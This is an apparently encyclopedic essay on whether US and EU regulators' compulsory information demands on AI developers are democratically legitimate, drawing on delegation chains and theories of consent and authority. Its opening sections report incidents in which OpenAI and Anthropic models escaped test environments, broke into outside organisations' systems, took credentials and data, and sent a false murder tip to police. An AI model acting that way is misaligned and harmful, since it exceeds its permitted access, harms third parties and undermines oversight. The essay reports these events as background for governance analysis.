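# Democratic legitimacy of regulators' powers to compel information from AI developers

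## How governments demand information from AI developers

An information demand is a legally binding order to produce documents, answer questions or testify. Tax offices, competition authorities and parliamentary committees have sent such orders to companies for generations. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI developers, receive them too. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, both sent demands to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

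The officials who demand information from AI developers are unelected. Americans elect a president and a Congress, while Europeans elect the European Parliament and the politicians who form their national governments. The power to question a company passes from these elected politicians to officials through laws, appointments and internal instructions. Democratic legitimacy here concerns whether those officials have the moral right to give such orders, and how much of that right they can trace back to voters.

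### What developers know and regulators do not

Outsiders cannot reconstruct a developer's test results, its logs of what its models did during those tests, or its records of which safeguards were running at the time. The developer may also have unreleased models. A regulator can try out a public chatbot, but it cannot examine a research model that exists only on the company's servers, and it may not know that the model exists.

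In July 2026 both companies made some of those records public. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had noticed a break-in. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July and announced the next day that several of them had got out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's longer account from August, attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company had never meant to release. The models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and they also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

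That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three outside organisations. In the worst case, they got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By then it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

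The Anthropic case is the more awkward of the two for a regulator. The victims didn't know they were victims, so they couldn't complain. No official could have ordered Anthropic to hand over documents about an event that the company itself didn't notice until it went looking.

Both companies published these accounts without being ordered to, and one company's disclosure prompted the other's search, so voluntary disclosure does some good. But the company decides what to disclose and when. Fortune (2026) described the details of the OpenAI incident as coming out piecemeal. By the end of July OpenAI had found that its models had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a bulletin from Thailand's computer emergency team.

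That does not necessarily mean OpenAI concealed anything. It was still investigating, and according to its August account, some of its managers had also lacked full information. In late May, one internal team had seen a model reach the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not recognize the significance of what the models were doing, and testing resumed. A company can't volunteer what its leaders have missed. An order for the raw logs might have revealed it, though an order for the company's summary of events probably would not have.

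Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but withheld the rest for now to protect the organisations that its models had entered. That is a fair reason, but outsiders could not check how much of the withheld material it applied to. Disclosure can also come late. Anthropic did not disclose until the autumn that one of its models had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, an episode that Infobae recounted in *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

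House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions in August, as Reuters reported in *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The FTC made its investigation public on 30 September. In October, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, sent its own requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

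### The types of demand

These communications all asked for much the same information, but they differ in who may send them and what happens to a company that declines.

| Type | Who issues it | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of enquiry | Any legislator or official | Nothing in law, though a subpoena may come later |
| Subpoena | A court, a legislature or an agency | Contempt proceedings; an agency must first get a court order |
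| Civil investigative demand | A US agency or state attorney general, before any lawsuit | The issuer asks a court to order compliance, and defying the court is contempt |
| Section 6(b) order | The FTC | A notice of default, then a penalty for each day after a 30-day grace period |
| Standing reporting duty | A legislature, by a law that covers every company of a certain kind | Whatever penalty the law sets |
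| Request for information | The European Commission, under the AI Act | A possible formal investigation, with fines for breaches of the Act |

Recipients of a letter of enquiry are free to ignore it, and many do, so it is not strictly an information demand. In November 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked a group of large companies for records about their donations to President Trump's ballroom project. The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*, a Reuters story, reported that major companies had ignored such investigations or withheld documents for the previous two years. Blumenthal warned in the new letters that subpoenas might follow in January. He could not use them sooner because the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections, gain the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, as Hendrix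 and Jackson note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

The FTC's October demands were civil investigative demands, though press reports often call them subpoenas. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that its consumer protection lawyers must use civil investigative demands, not ordinary subpoenas, to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena can obtain existing documents or oral testimony, while a civil investigative demand can also make a company write new reports and answer questions. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands sent to OpenAI and Anthropic were 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

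The governing statute, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (Commerce and Trade), requires the FTC to state in each demand what conduct it is investigating and which law applies. The company must answer questions under oath, and someone with knowledge of the facts must swear that the documents it hands over include everything the demand covers. These oaths are the biggest practical difference from a voluntary account such as a blog post, because a company that leaves something out must explain an employee's false oath as well as the omission.

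The FTC cannot itself punish anyone for ignoring a civil investigative demand. It has to petition a federal district court, and only a person who then disobeys the court's final order is in contempt. Orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act are stronger because ignoring them brings daily penalties, although the agency still has to sue to collect. The FTC can use these orders for broad studies without suspecting any particular company. *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, in The National Law Review, reports that in October 2026 the agency sent them to nine companies to find out how they use personal data to set prices and pay, and gave them 45 days to answer.

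Standing duties instead require companies to come forward before any official suspects anything. Firms planning a large merger must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait before closing the deal. Drug makers must file certain agreements with rivals within ten business days. Such a duty is the natural answer to incidents like Anthropic's, where no outsider knew what to ask for. The United States has something similar for AI. Infobae reported that a task force created by President Trump, with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as co-chair, told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were late with some of those reports. Whether lateness has any legal consequence depends on whether a statute authorizes the instruction, because a task force cannot create a binding duty merely by announcing one.

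The European request for information is more like the FTC's demands than like a letter. Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning formal proceedings in December 2026 while it assessed the two companies' replies.

### Legality, legitimacy and popularity

A demand is lawful if the body that issued it had the legal power to do so and followed the rules for using that power. It is popular if people approve of it. Legitimacy is an institution's moral right to issue binding orders. Lawfulness and popularity don't settle whether an institution has that right, since any of the three can exist without the others.

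A group needs more than public support to have the right to demand information from AI developers. In an AP-NORC poll that CBS News cited in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. If a campaign group with similar support ordered OpenAI to hand over its incident logs, most people might approve, but the order would have no legal force, and nobody would have given the group the right to issue it.

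A demand for information can be lawful without being democratically legitimate. Under apartheid, South African police could order Black adults to produce a pass book on the spot and arrest those who failed to. These demands were lawful because parliament had enacted the pass laws, but the people subject to them had no real say in choosing that parliament, and they protested against the laws in huge numbers.

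Legitimacy without legality or public support is harder to picture. Suppose the FTC has the moral right to question AI developers, and one of its staff lawyers signs a demand for millions of users' private chats. The order is unlawful, because the statute requires a commissioner's signature, and the users would probably hate it. The FTC also seems to have no moral right to issue this particular order, since doing so breaks its own statute. But the missing signature is a flaw in the order and doesn't change the agency's moral standing, which would be the same if a commissioner signed a fresh copy the next morning.

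A judge who enforces an agency's demand for information has decided that the demand is lawful, but not whether the agency should have the power to make it.

### The chain of delegation behind one demand

The chain of delegation is the sequence of elections, appointments, laws and instructions that links voters to the official who signs. For the civil investigative demand that the FTC sent to Anthropic in October 2026, it has six links:

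1. **Election.** Voters choose the members of Congress and, through the Electoral College, the president.
2. **Statute.** Congress created the FTC in 1914 and gave it the power to issue civil investigative demands in 1980.
3. **Appointment.** The president nominates the FTC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them. The president can also dismiss them at will, since the Supreme Court's ruling of 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.
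4. **Resolution.** The commissioners vote to authorise compulsory demands on a given subject. The FTC has a resolution that covers investigations of AI products and services, which the commissioners approved 3-0 and which lasts ten years. The October demands may rest on that resolution or on another.
5. **Signature.** One commissioner signs the demand, and may not hand that task to anyone else.
6. **Investigation.** FTC employees serve the demand, take custody of the documents and, where there is testimony, question the witness under oath.

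If the company refuses, a federal judge joins the sequence, and voters have no way to remove a judge.

The links vary widely in age. The youngest people who voted in 1978 for the House that helped pass the 1980 law are now about 66. A ten-year resolution can easily remain in force after the commissioners who approved it have left. Today's voters still have some control over the power because Congress could take it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out this option. Taking the power back would be difficult. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, expected a president to veto any such law, so Congress might need enough votes to override the veto.

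Accountability is supposed to run back along the same links. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted James Madison on "the chain of dependence", in which officers depend on the president and the president on the community. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that officials must be removable to remain accountable to the president, "and the President to the people" (quoted by Ballotpedia).

On that view, the ruling strengthened the third link and also changed the terms of the second. When Congress gave the FTC this power in 1980, the law still barred a president from dismissing commissioners without cause. Both Gorsuch and the three dissenting justices suggested that Congress might never have delegated so much to such agencies without that protection. The commissioner who signs a demand today therefore answers more directly to an elected president than Congress intended when it granted the power.

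## Whether voters' consent carries through several delegations

Voters did not elect the FTC commissioner who signed the October demand to Anthropic. The usual defence of the demand is that voters authorised it indirectly, through a chain of delegation from voters to the commissioner. If each step passed on the right to act in the voters' name, the demand is in effect an order from the public.

This defence relies on indirect consent, the idea that people agree to an official's orders by voting for, or accepting, whoever empowered that official. It could fail if voting doesn't express agreement to anything, if elected representatives have no right to pass their power on, or if, after enough delegations, the official's actions have little to do with what voters wanted. It may also fail for those who must obey but have no vote, including companies.

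### Acting in someone else's name

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), explained what it means for one person to act in another's name. The person who performs the act is the actor, and the person who owns it is the author. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor gets it by commission from someone who already had that right. If a farmer commissions an agent to sell a field, the sale binds her as if she had signed it herself. But if the agent includes her tractor in the sale, she can keep it because she didn't authorize him to sell it.

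Hobbes based the state on such a commission. Everyone agrees with everyone else to authorise one ruler or assembly, and each person is then the author of whatever that ruler or assembly does. He wanted this commission to be unlimited, so he concluded that subjects could never accuse their ruler of breaking it. Few people accept that now, but Hobbes also described a limited kind of commission. When people restrict what their representative may do, "none of them owneth more, than they gave him commission to Act".

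Democracies give only limited authority. An American voter would then be an author of the FTC's demand to Anthropic only if the demand stayed within the purpose and scope that the statute and the FTC's own resolution set. Hobbes also thought that anyone who makes an agreement with someone through an agent may ask for proof of the agent's authority, and is not bound if the agent shows none. The FTC's duty to state in each demand what conduct it is investigating, and under which law, serves a similar purpose.

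On this account, authority passed through six commissions is as good as authority passed through one, as long as each commission covered the appointment of the next agent. If one of the commissions was invalid, every agent after it acts only on their own authority.

*Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* (McGarry, 2026) rejects the idea that voters' consent carries through to officials. The essay, published on the website of an American taxpayers' group, opposes heavy regulation of AI. Its main example is the Defense Department's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. McGarry argues that the administration's officials acted for their own reasons, and that holding office does not make them the American people.

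That is surely right about the officials' motives, but authorisation depends on what the principal permitted, not on the agent's motive. An agent who sells the field because he wants his fee has still sold it on the farmer's behalf. McGarry's point about majorities is better. 50.1% of the population may agree on something briefly, which is a weak basis for speaking of the will of the people.

### Whether a delegate may delegate

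Under an old legal maxim, *delegata potestas non potest delegari*, someone who holds a delegated power cannot delegate it again. Taken literally, the maxim would rule out nearly every demand an agency sends.

John Locke made the same claim about legislatures in the *Second Treatise* (1689). He argued in section 141 that only the people can decide who makes their laws. They gave the legislature a power "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators", so it cannot transfer that power, and nobody has to obey laws made by anyone else. American courts have a version of this principle, the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to guide how an agency uses its power.

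Locke's conclusion depends on what the people granted. If they had told their legislature that it could appoint other lawmakers, his argument would not apply. People often grant authority with permission to delegate it, and often without. A client who hires a law firm expects junior staff to do some of the drafting, while a patient who picked a particular surgeon could rightly object to a substitute. The maxim is a sensible guess about what a principal probably meant when nobody wrote it down, but it is much less convincing as a universal truth about power.

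Whether Locke's objection applies also depends on whether an information demand is lawmaking. He did not object to the legislature appointing magistrates to settle disputes under existing law. An order for Anthropic's incident logs applies an existing statute to one company, which is closer to a magistrate's work. If the FTC ordered all AI developers to report every incident within three days, it would be making a rule for a whole industry, and section 141 would fully apply.

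Locke wanted people to live under settled, published laws so that they could know their duties in advance, and he feared rulers who acted on whatever they had just decided. But the distinction between settled law and a fresh decision isn't always clear. The ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices is published, but nobody could have worked out from those words that it covered a model escaping from a test environment, so someone at the FTC had to decide that it might.

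Even a valid delegation has limits. In Locke's example, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon but can't order him to hand over a penny, because taking the soldier's money has nothing to do with the purpose of military command. Similarly, an official's right to demand a company's records of a security failure would not include a right to a list of the company's political donations.

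### Germany's unbroken chain

German constitutional lawyers have turned the idea of a chain into a legal test. Article 20(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, provides that all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it "through elections and other votes and through specific legislative, executive and judicial bodies". Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a legal scholar who later sat on the Federal Constitutional Court, asked how a government can hold authority that still belongs to the people. As the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, summarises his answer, an uninterrupted chain of legitimation must connect officials to the people, even if those officials act in the people's interest. The foundation's *Grundlagenwerke des Verfassungsrechts* adds that the chain must cover every act of the state, even when the state acts under private law, as an ordinary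 buyer or seller would.

The idea is older than Böckenförde's version. Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, traces it to the scholar Ulrich Scheuner's remark at a 1957 conference about a chain running from the people through parliament to the government. The Constitutional Court first used the term in December 1974, long before Böckenförde became a judge there, and a later decision required the chain to be uninterrupted.

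The doctrine distinguishes personal legitimation from legitimation of content. An official has personal legitimation if a chain of appointments and elections connects her to the voters. Her decisions have legitimation of content if they follow from parliament's laws and from the instructions of a minister who answers to parliament. More of one can make up for some shortage of the other. Judges, for instance, take no instructions, so statutes have to control their decisions more tightly.

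For the FTC, these are separate routes back to the voters. A commissioner's appointment traces back through the Senate and the president, while the content of a demand traces back through the FTC's resolution to the Congress that passed the 1980 law. Before *Slaughter*, a strict follower of Böckenförde would probably have found the second route too weak, because the president had little power to direct commissioners. Since that ruling, the agency looks more like a German ministry.

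This kind of test is practical because people can take any demand, check who signed it and under what law, and look for a gap. But it only traces where the authority came from, so a demand might pass even if hardly any voter knew that the agency existed. The Constitutional Court itself has loosened the test, and in 2002 it allowed self-governing water associations to operate without a complete chain.

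The German doctrine also requires less of individual citizens than Hobbes did, because authority comes from the people as a body and nobody has to show that each person agreed. It therefore matters who belongs to the people. Foreign residents have to obey German officials, but Germany's first attempts to give them the vote were rejected. Oestmann (2023), in *Konzept und Geschichte der Staatsbürgerschaft bei Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde*, notes that Böckenförde shared responsibility for that rejection.

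### How much of the voters' choice survives

A chain of delegation can be complete and still produce decisions that most voters oppose. This can happen at the election itself. Suppose each of the 435 US House districts had 1,001 voters and two candidates. A party that won 501 votes in each of 218 districts, and none elsewhere, would control the House with 109,218 of 435,435 votes, or about 25%.

No real election is that lopsided, because no party gets zero votes in half the country. Milder cases do happen, as in 2012, when Republicans won a comfortable House majority although Democratic candidates received over a million more votes.

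Locke treated a taxpayer's own consent as the same thing as the consent of the majority, given "either by themselves, or their Representatives", and missed that a majority of the representatives can represent a minority of the voters. A defender of the House could reply that Americans have accepted the district system and therefore whatever result it produces. That's a fair reply, but it relies on consent to the electoral rules, which nobody asked today's voters to give.

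The problem is worse for House subpoenas than for the FTC's demands. A party with a quarter of the votes could run House investigations by itself, but it could not have passed the 1980 law without the Senate and the president.

Further losses can occur after the election. Political scientists study these losses with principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) and can't watch everything the agent does. Suppose that officials face a yes-or-no question, such as whether to demand a company's logs. Each agent gives the same answer as the principal directly above with probability *p*, independently of everyone else.

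An agent can end up agreeing with the voters in two ways. Either the principal agreed with the voters and the agent followed, or the principal departed from the voters and the agent departed from the principal, so that the errors cancelled out. If *a* is the chance that the principal agrees with the voters, the agent's chance is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). Each step therefore multiplies the distance from one half by 2*p* − 1. Since the voters agree with themselves, the starting point is *a* = 1, and the chance of agreement after *k* steps is

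(1 + (2*p* − 1)^*k*) / 2.

With *p* = 0.8, agreement is 80% after one step, 68% after two, 61% after three and 56% after four. The last official then does what the voters wanted only slightly more often than chance, even though every agent in the chain was fairly faithful.

The choice of 0.8 is arbitrary, and with *p* = 0.95, agreement after four steps would still be 83%. The assumption of independence is more doubtful. The people above agents choose them for their views and can overrule or replace them, so agents do not drift at random. Müller's *Political parties in parliamentary democracies* (2000) describes parties as the main mechanism that makes delegation and accountability work in Western Europe. If one party fills every post after the election and its members always follow the party line, agreement stays at 80% at every later step, but if the party misjudged the voters at the start,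 everyone below repeats its mistake.

In the political scientist Kaare Strøm's ideal parliamentary system, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Delegation and accountability in parliamentary democracies*, power passes down a single chain in which each agent has one principal. Voters choose members of parliament, who choose a prime minister, who chooses ministers, who direct civil servants. Wikisum's companion notes, *Agency and parliamentary democracy*, summarise his comparison with presidential systems. Parliamentary systems rely more on controls before the agent takes office, since colleagues observe a future prime minister for years. Presidential systems rely more on checks afterwards because voters can elect an outsider.

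The Senate examines FTC nominees before they take office, and the statute limits what information commissioners may demand. Afterwards, Congress can hold hearings, cut the agency's budget or repeal its power to compel information, and the president can dismiss commissioners. Commissioners therefore answer to both Congress and the president. If the two want opposite things, both can claim to speak for the voters, and voters may struggle to work out whom to blame.

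Where a check operates also matters. Suppose that in the illustration, with *p* = 0.8, every principal reverses half of the agent's departures. This is equivalent to raising *p* to 0.9, and it raises agreement after four steps from 56% to 70%. If nobody checks along the way but the voters reverse half of the wrong decisions at the end, agreement rises to 78%. Checks inside the chain are less effective because they also bring agents back into line with principals who have already departed from the voters. For example, when a president dismisses a commissioner who has departed from the president's wishes, this helps voters only if the president agrees with them.

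Voters rarely get to make that final check, partly because they don't see most demands. They may also have no opinion to check against. Few people who voted in 2024 had a view on whether the FTC should collect logs from AI security tests. The illustration also measures agreement rather than authority. If a client gives a lawyer the power to settle a case, the settlement stands even if it is for less than the client hoped. The falling percentages are a good reason to want oversight, but they don't show that the last official has no right to give orders.

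### What voters and non-voters have agreed to

All of this assumes that voters gave some authority in the first place. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that hardly any of them did. Simmons says that to consent is to give someone else a right to act where normally only you may, and that people can do this only knowingly, intentionally and voluntarily.

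Simmons accepts that silence can count. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members have agreed to the change. Silence works here because it meets five conditions:

- The people present know that the situation calls for their consent.
- They have a definite period in which to object, and they know how.
- They know when that period ends.
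- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not cost them dearly.

If the only way to object were to cut off an arm, as Simmons puts it, silence would show nothing.

Elections do badly on this test. The political theorist John Plamenatz held that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons replies that most people vote without any idea of consenting to anything, and that a vote shows approval, which is an attitude. Consent, by contrast, is an act that people can perform whether or not they approve.

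The reply seems a little too strong when applied to people who voted for the winner. They chose someone for an office whose powers are public, which is much like giving an agent a general commission. A person who votes for a president because of food prices still knows, or could easily find out, that presidents appoint regulators.

It is harder to show that people who voted for the loser consented. Hobbes held that everyone authorises the winner, including those who voted against. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* explains how this might work. Everyone first agrees to form a community, and that agreement has to include a promise to accept majority decisions, since a group that needed unanimity every time would fall apart almost at once.

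Simmons points out that people's ancestors could not have made the unanimous agreement on their behalf, because nobody can authorise an agent before being born. Without that agreement, majority rule binds people who never accepted it, which consent theory was supposed to forbid. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), made a similar complaint about the English settlement of 1689, which Locke's admirers treated as a triumph of consent. By his count, a majority of seven hundred people had decided the matter for nearly ten million.

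Plamenatz also counted abstaining as indirect consent. An abstainer has a deadline and an easy way to vote against a candidate, but she can't refuse the winner's authority, because no ballot offers that option and she will have to obey no matter what she does. If voting for the winner, voting for the loser and staying at home all count as consent, nobody can withhold it, so it isn't consent in any useful sense. Jeremy Bentham mocked this sort of reasoning in a passage that Simmons quotes, in which a sultan of Morocco assures his people that they obey only laws that have their "virtual consent", because he made the laws and he is their virtual representative.

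Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as they do so. Hume replied that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language cannot freely choose to leave, so his staying does not show that he consents. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea.

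Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought that hardly any government had ever had it. He still held that people ought to obey, because society could not survive otherwise. In *Obligation and Consent—II* (1966), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin tried to keep more of Locke's theory. She took it to be about hypothetical consent, so that whether you must obey depends on the character of the government, and specifically on whether it is one that "you ought to consent to", rather than on any act of yours or anyone else's.

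Simmons thinks this misreads Locke. He compares two promises to a friend, one to help with a murder and one to hand over half a year's income. Only the second is binding, because the wrongness of murder cancels the first. But the duty to hand over the money still comes from the promise, not from the decency of the act. Similarly, Locke could have thought that consent creates the duty to obey and that tyranny cancels it.

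Whoever is right about Locke, Pitkin's version is easier to defend for modern states because it doesn't require anyone to show when 340 million people agreed. It treats the chain of delegation as one of the features that make a government worth accepting, along with courts and fair procedures, rather than as a way to carry consent from voters to officials. But a wise and decent government without elections might also be worth accepting, and elections would then lose most of their special importance.

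### What a company can agree to

Anthropic has no vote, and on Hobbes's account it cannot authorise anything. Hobbes held that someone can act on behalf of a hospital or a bridge, but only with authority from the people who own or govern it. He added that such arrangements are possible only once a state exists. That weakens any complaint that the state is intruding on a company from outside, since a company can own documents and sign contracts only because the law allows it to.

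The people who found a company come closer to real consent than most citizens do. Hume thought that the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Founders are in much the same position, because they choose where to incorporate, usually with legal advice, and could decide not to. When Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021, the FTC had been able to issue civil investigative demands for 41 years. On Simmons's conditions, their choice looks more like the board meeting example than the ship example.

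The comparison gets weaker as the company grows. A firm with large data centres and thousands of American staff can't move abroad without great expense, so its staying is weaker evidence of consent than its arrival was. Its founders also agreed to the general system of law, at a time when nobody could have listed its future demands. That agreement covers orders within the FTC's mandate but not orders outside it, just as the farmer's commission didn't cover the tractor.

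Locke thought that foreigners who live under a government's protection must obey its laws but do not become members of the society, so someone can owe obedience without having a vote. Companies fit this category well. A company is not a person who could be wronged by being denied a vote, and many of its owners and employees vote as citizens. It can also lobby and donate, so it may have more influence over Congress than any voter has. Locke's category doesn't excuse the South African pass laws, because the people who lived under those laws had no other society where they were members and could vote. Developers that sell into a country from abroad are a harder case, because they may not have settled there.

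McGarry would still want to protect companies from such orders. Following Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, McGarry sees a business like Anthropic as a centre of power that can stand between individuals and the state. That is a reason to keep the orders narrow and let companies contest them, but it doesn't show that the officials who send them lack authority.

A demand for testimony falls on a person, who must answer under oath and may have had no part in founding the company. An engineer from Toronto who took a job in San Francisco as an adult cannot vote in the United States, but she resembles Hume's foreigner, who knew the country's laws before choosing to settle there. Her colleague who was born in San Francisco can vote, but is more like Hume's man who was carried onto a ship asleep, because neither chose to be there.

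## What else could make a demand legitimate

Few voters have consented to a regulator's orders in any strict sense. Several philosophers and political scientists have tried to explain the right to give orders without relying on consent, and a single case makes their accounts easier to compare. A developer has tested whether an unreleased model can break into other companies' computers, and has not published the results. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents orders the developer to hand over the results. The developer's managers think the model is safe enough to keep working on and would rather not share them.

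### Doing better by following orders

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify someone in subjecting her will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority has to be useful to the people under it. Someone has authority over you if following her orders would help you act on the reasons you already have better than working things out yourself would. A patient who knows no medicine already has reason to take whatever will cure him, and he will probably do better at that by following his doctor. She therefore has authority over him about which drugs to take, but not about whom to marry.

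The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out two further parts of the theory. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The order then replaces some of those reasons, so people shouldn't just weigh it alongside them. For example, a patient who weighs the doctor's instructions against his own hunches loses most of the benefit of having a doctor.

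The developer already has a strong reason to stop its model from breaking into strangers' computers. A regulator may have legitimate authority here even though the developer probably knows far more about the model. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) describes a sick doctor who knows slightly more about his illness than a colleague does. The colleague may still have authority over his treatment, because the patient is too emotionally involved to judge it well. A developer that has spent years and a fortune on a model is in much the same position. A regulator that sees several companies' results may also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

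A regulator may have this kind of authority over a careless developer but not over a careful one, even if it makes the same demand of both. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* describes "authority gaps", where a state enforces laws that do not morally bind some of the people they apply to. This is a problem in practice because every developer is likely to think it is careful.

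Hershovitz objects that Raz's test depends only on the orders, not on how anyone arrived at them, so a dictator with excellent judgment would pass. *The Limits of Razian Authority* rejects the charge that Raz put no limits on what an authority may order, but finds this objection about procedure stronger. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that Raz cannot explain why democratic decisions should be sounder than others, so his theory gives democracy no special claim to obedience.

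The philosopher Stephen Darwall raised a different problem. A client might make more money by obeying her financial adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she do so. Similarly, a private testing laboratory might judge AI risks better than any government but still couldn't order a developer to hand over its results.

Raz had two replies. He accepted that it is sometimes more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. That could explain the client's freedom to invest badly, but it doesn't help much with the laboratory, because a company has a weaker claim to make its own mistakes when strangers bear the risk. He also held that someone can have the power to create duties without having a right to be obeyed. The developer might then have a duty to hand over the results without owing that duty to the regulator. This is consistent, but a regulator that threatens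 to take the developer to court is claiming a right to be obeyed.

### When refusing would be wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the philosopher David Estlund argues that someone can acquire a right to be obeyed without anyone's agreement, which many people deny. He begins with other duties that "simply befall us", such as the duty to help someone in need. On his theory of normative consent, if it would be wrong for you to refuse to accept someone's authority, your refusal doesn't count, and that person has authority over you as if you had agreed.

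Estlund's best-known example, from *Democratic Authority* (2008), is a plane crash. A flight attendant organising help for the injured tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says, and he refuses. Since refusing is wrong, Estlund concludes that the passenger must follow her instructions anyway.

The developer's refusal looks similar if the model is dangerous. The people whose computers the model might enter can't check the results themselves, and it seems wrong to stop everyone outside the company from looking. Refusing might be reasonable if the regulator had a history of leaking secrets or passing them to rival companies, and the regulator would then have no authority of this kind.

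Estlund's theory relies on a comparison with forced consent. Consent given at gunpoint is void, so perhaps a wrongful refusal to consent is void too. But voiding forced consent returns everyone to the starting point, where nobody had authority, and voiding a wrongful refusal seems to do the same. Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, similarly objects that voiding a refusal does not establish authority. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues more generally that theories modelled on consent keep too few of its virtues to justify political obligation.

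A defender of Estlund could reply that if the attendant on the plane tells the passenger to fetch blankets when he would have fetched water, he does seem obliged to fetch blankets. That suggests he has a duty to follow her instructions as well as a duty to help. But the plane has one obvious person in charge. If three competent regulators all demanded the developer's results, Estlund's theory would not settle which of them the developer would be wrong to refuse.

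### Expert bodies judged by results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf wrote that governments can gain democratic legitimacy from their inputs, when their decisions reflect what citizens want, or from their outputs, when their decisions solve citizens' problems. Giandomenico Majone, also a political scientist, defended independent agencies largely on the second ground in *Regulating Europe* (1996) and later work. Politicians face elections every few years, so people have good reason to doubt their long-term promises. An agency that politicians can't easily interfere with is more likely to keep such promises.

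Majone thought independent agencies were suitable for policies that aim to make everyone better off, but that elected politicians should decide whether to take from one group and give to another. He also wanted agencies to have narrow goals, explain their decisions and answer to courts.

In the test-results case, a minister might hesitate to question a developer that is about to announce thousands of jobs in her constituency. An independent agency with staff who can understand the results has less reason to hesitate.

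Independence makes an agency harder to control. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes this problem in American law. Legislatures create agencies partly because they cannot follow a technical field themselves. The agency then knows more than the people who are supposed to control it, and it may start to pursue its own goals or the industry's. Judges often cannot tell whether the agency was right about a technical matter, but they can check whether it gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence.

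An agency that deals with rare disasters is also hard to judge by its results. If the model never breaks into anything, nobody can be sure whether the regulator's demand made any difference. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix, replying to Majone in 2006, argued that much regulation creates winners and losers, so the purely technical policies he had in mind are scarcer than he thought. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, similarly worries that when experts settle disputes about AI through technical standards, they exclude many of the people affected and rarely consider whether AI belongs in a field such as child protection at all.

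A supporter of Majone could reply that the test-results demand is one of the easier cases, because the number of times the model broke into a computer is a fact, and political judgment comes in only when deciding how many is too many. That's mostly right, although the regulator already made a small political judgment by choosing to ask about break-ins rather than, say, the model's effect on jobs.

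### An equal say, and how much of it reaches an agency

The philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory of legitimacy centres on procedure. People who live under the same laws disagree about justice, and each thinks the others are mistaken. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat these people as equals in a way they can all see. Giving everyone an equal say in making the law does this, even for those who lose the vote. Anyone who then defies the law because she is sure she knows better is claiming a larger say than everyone else.

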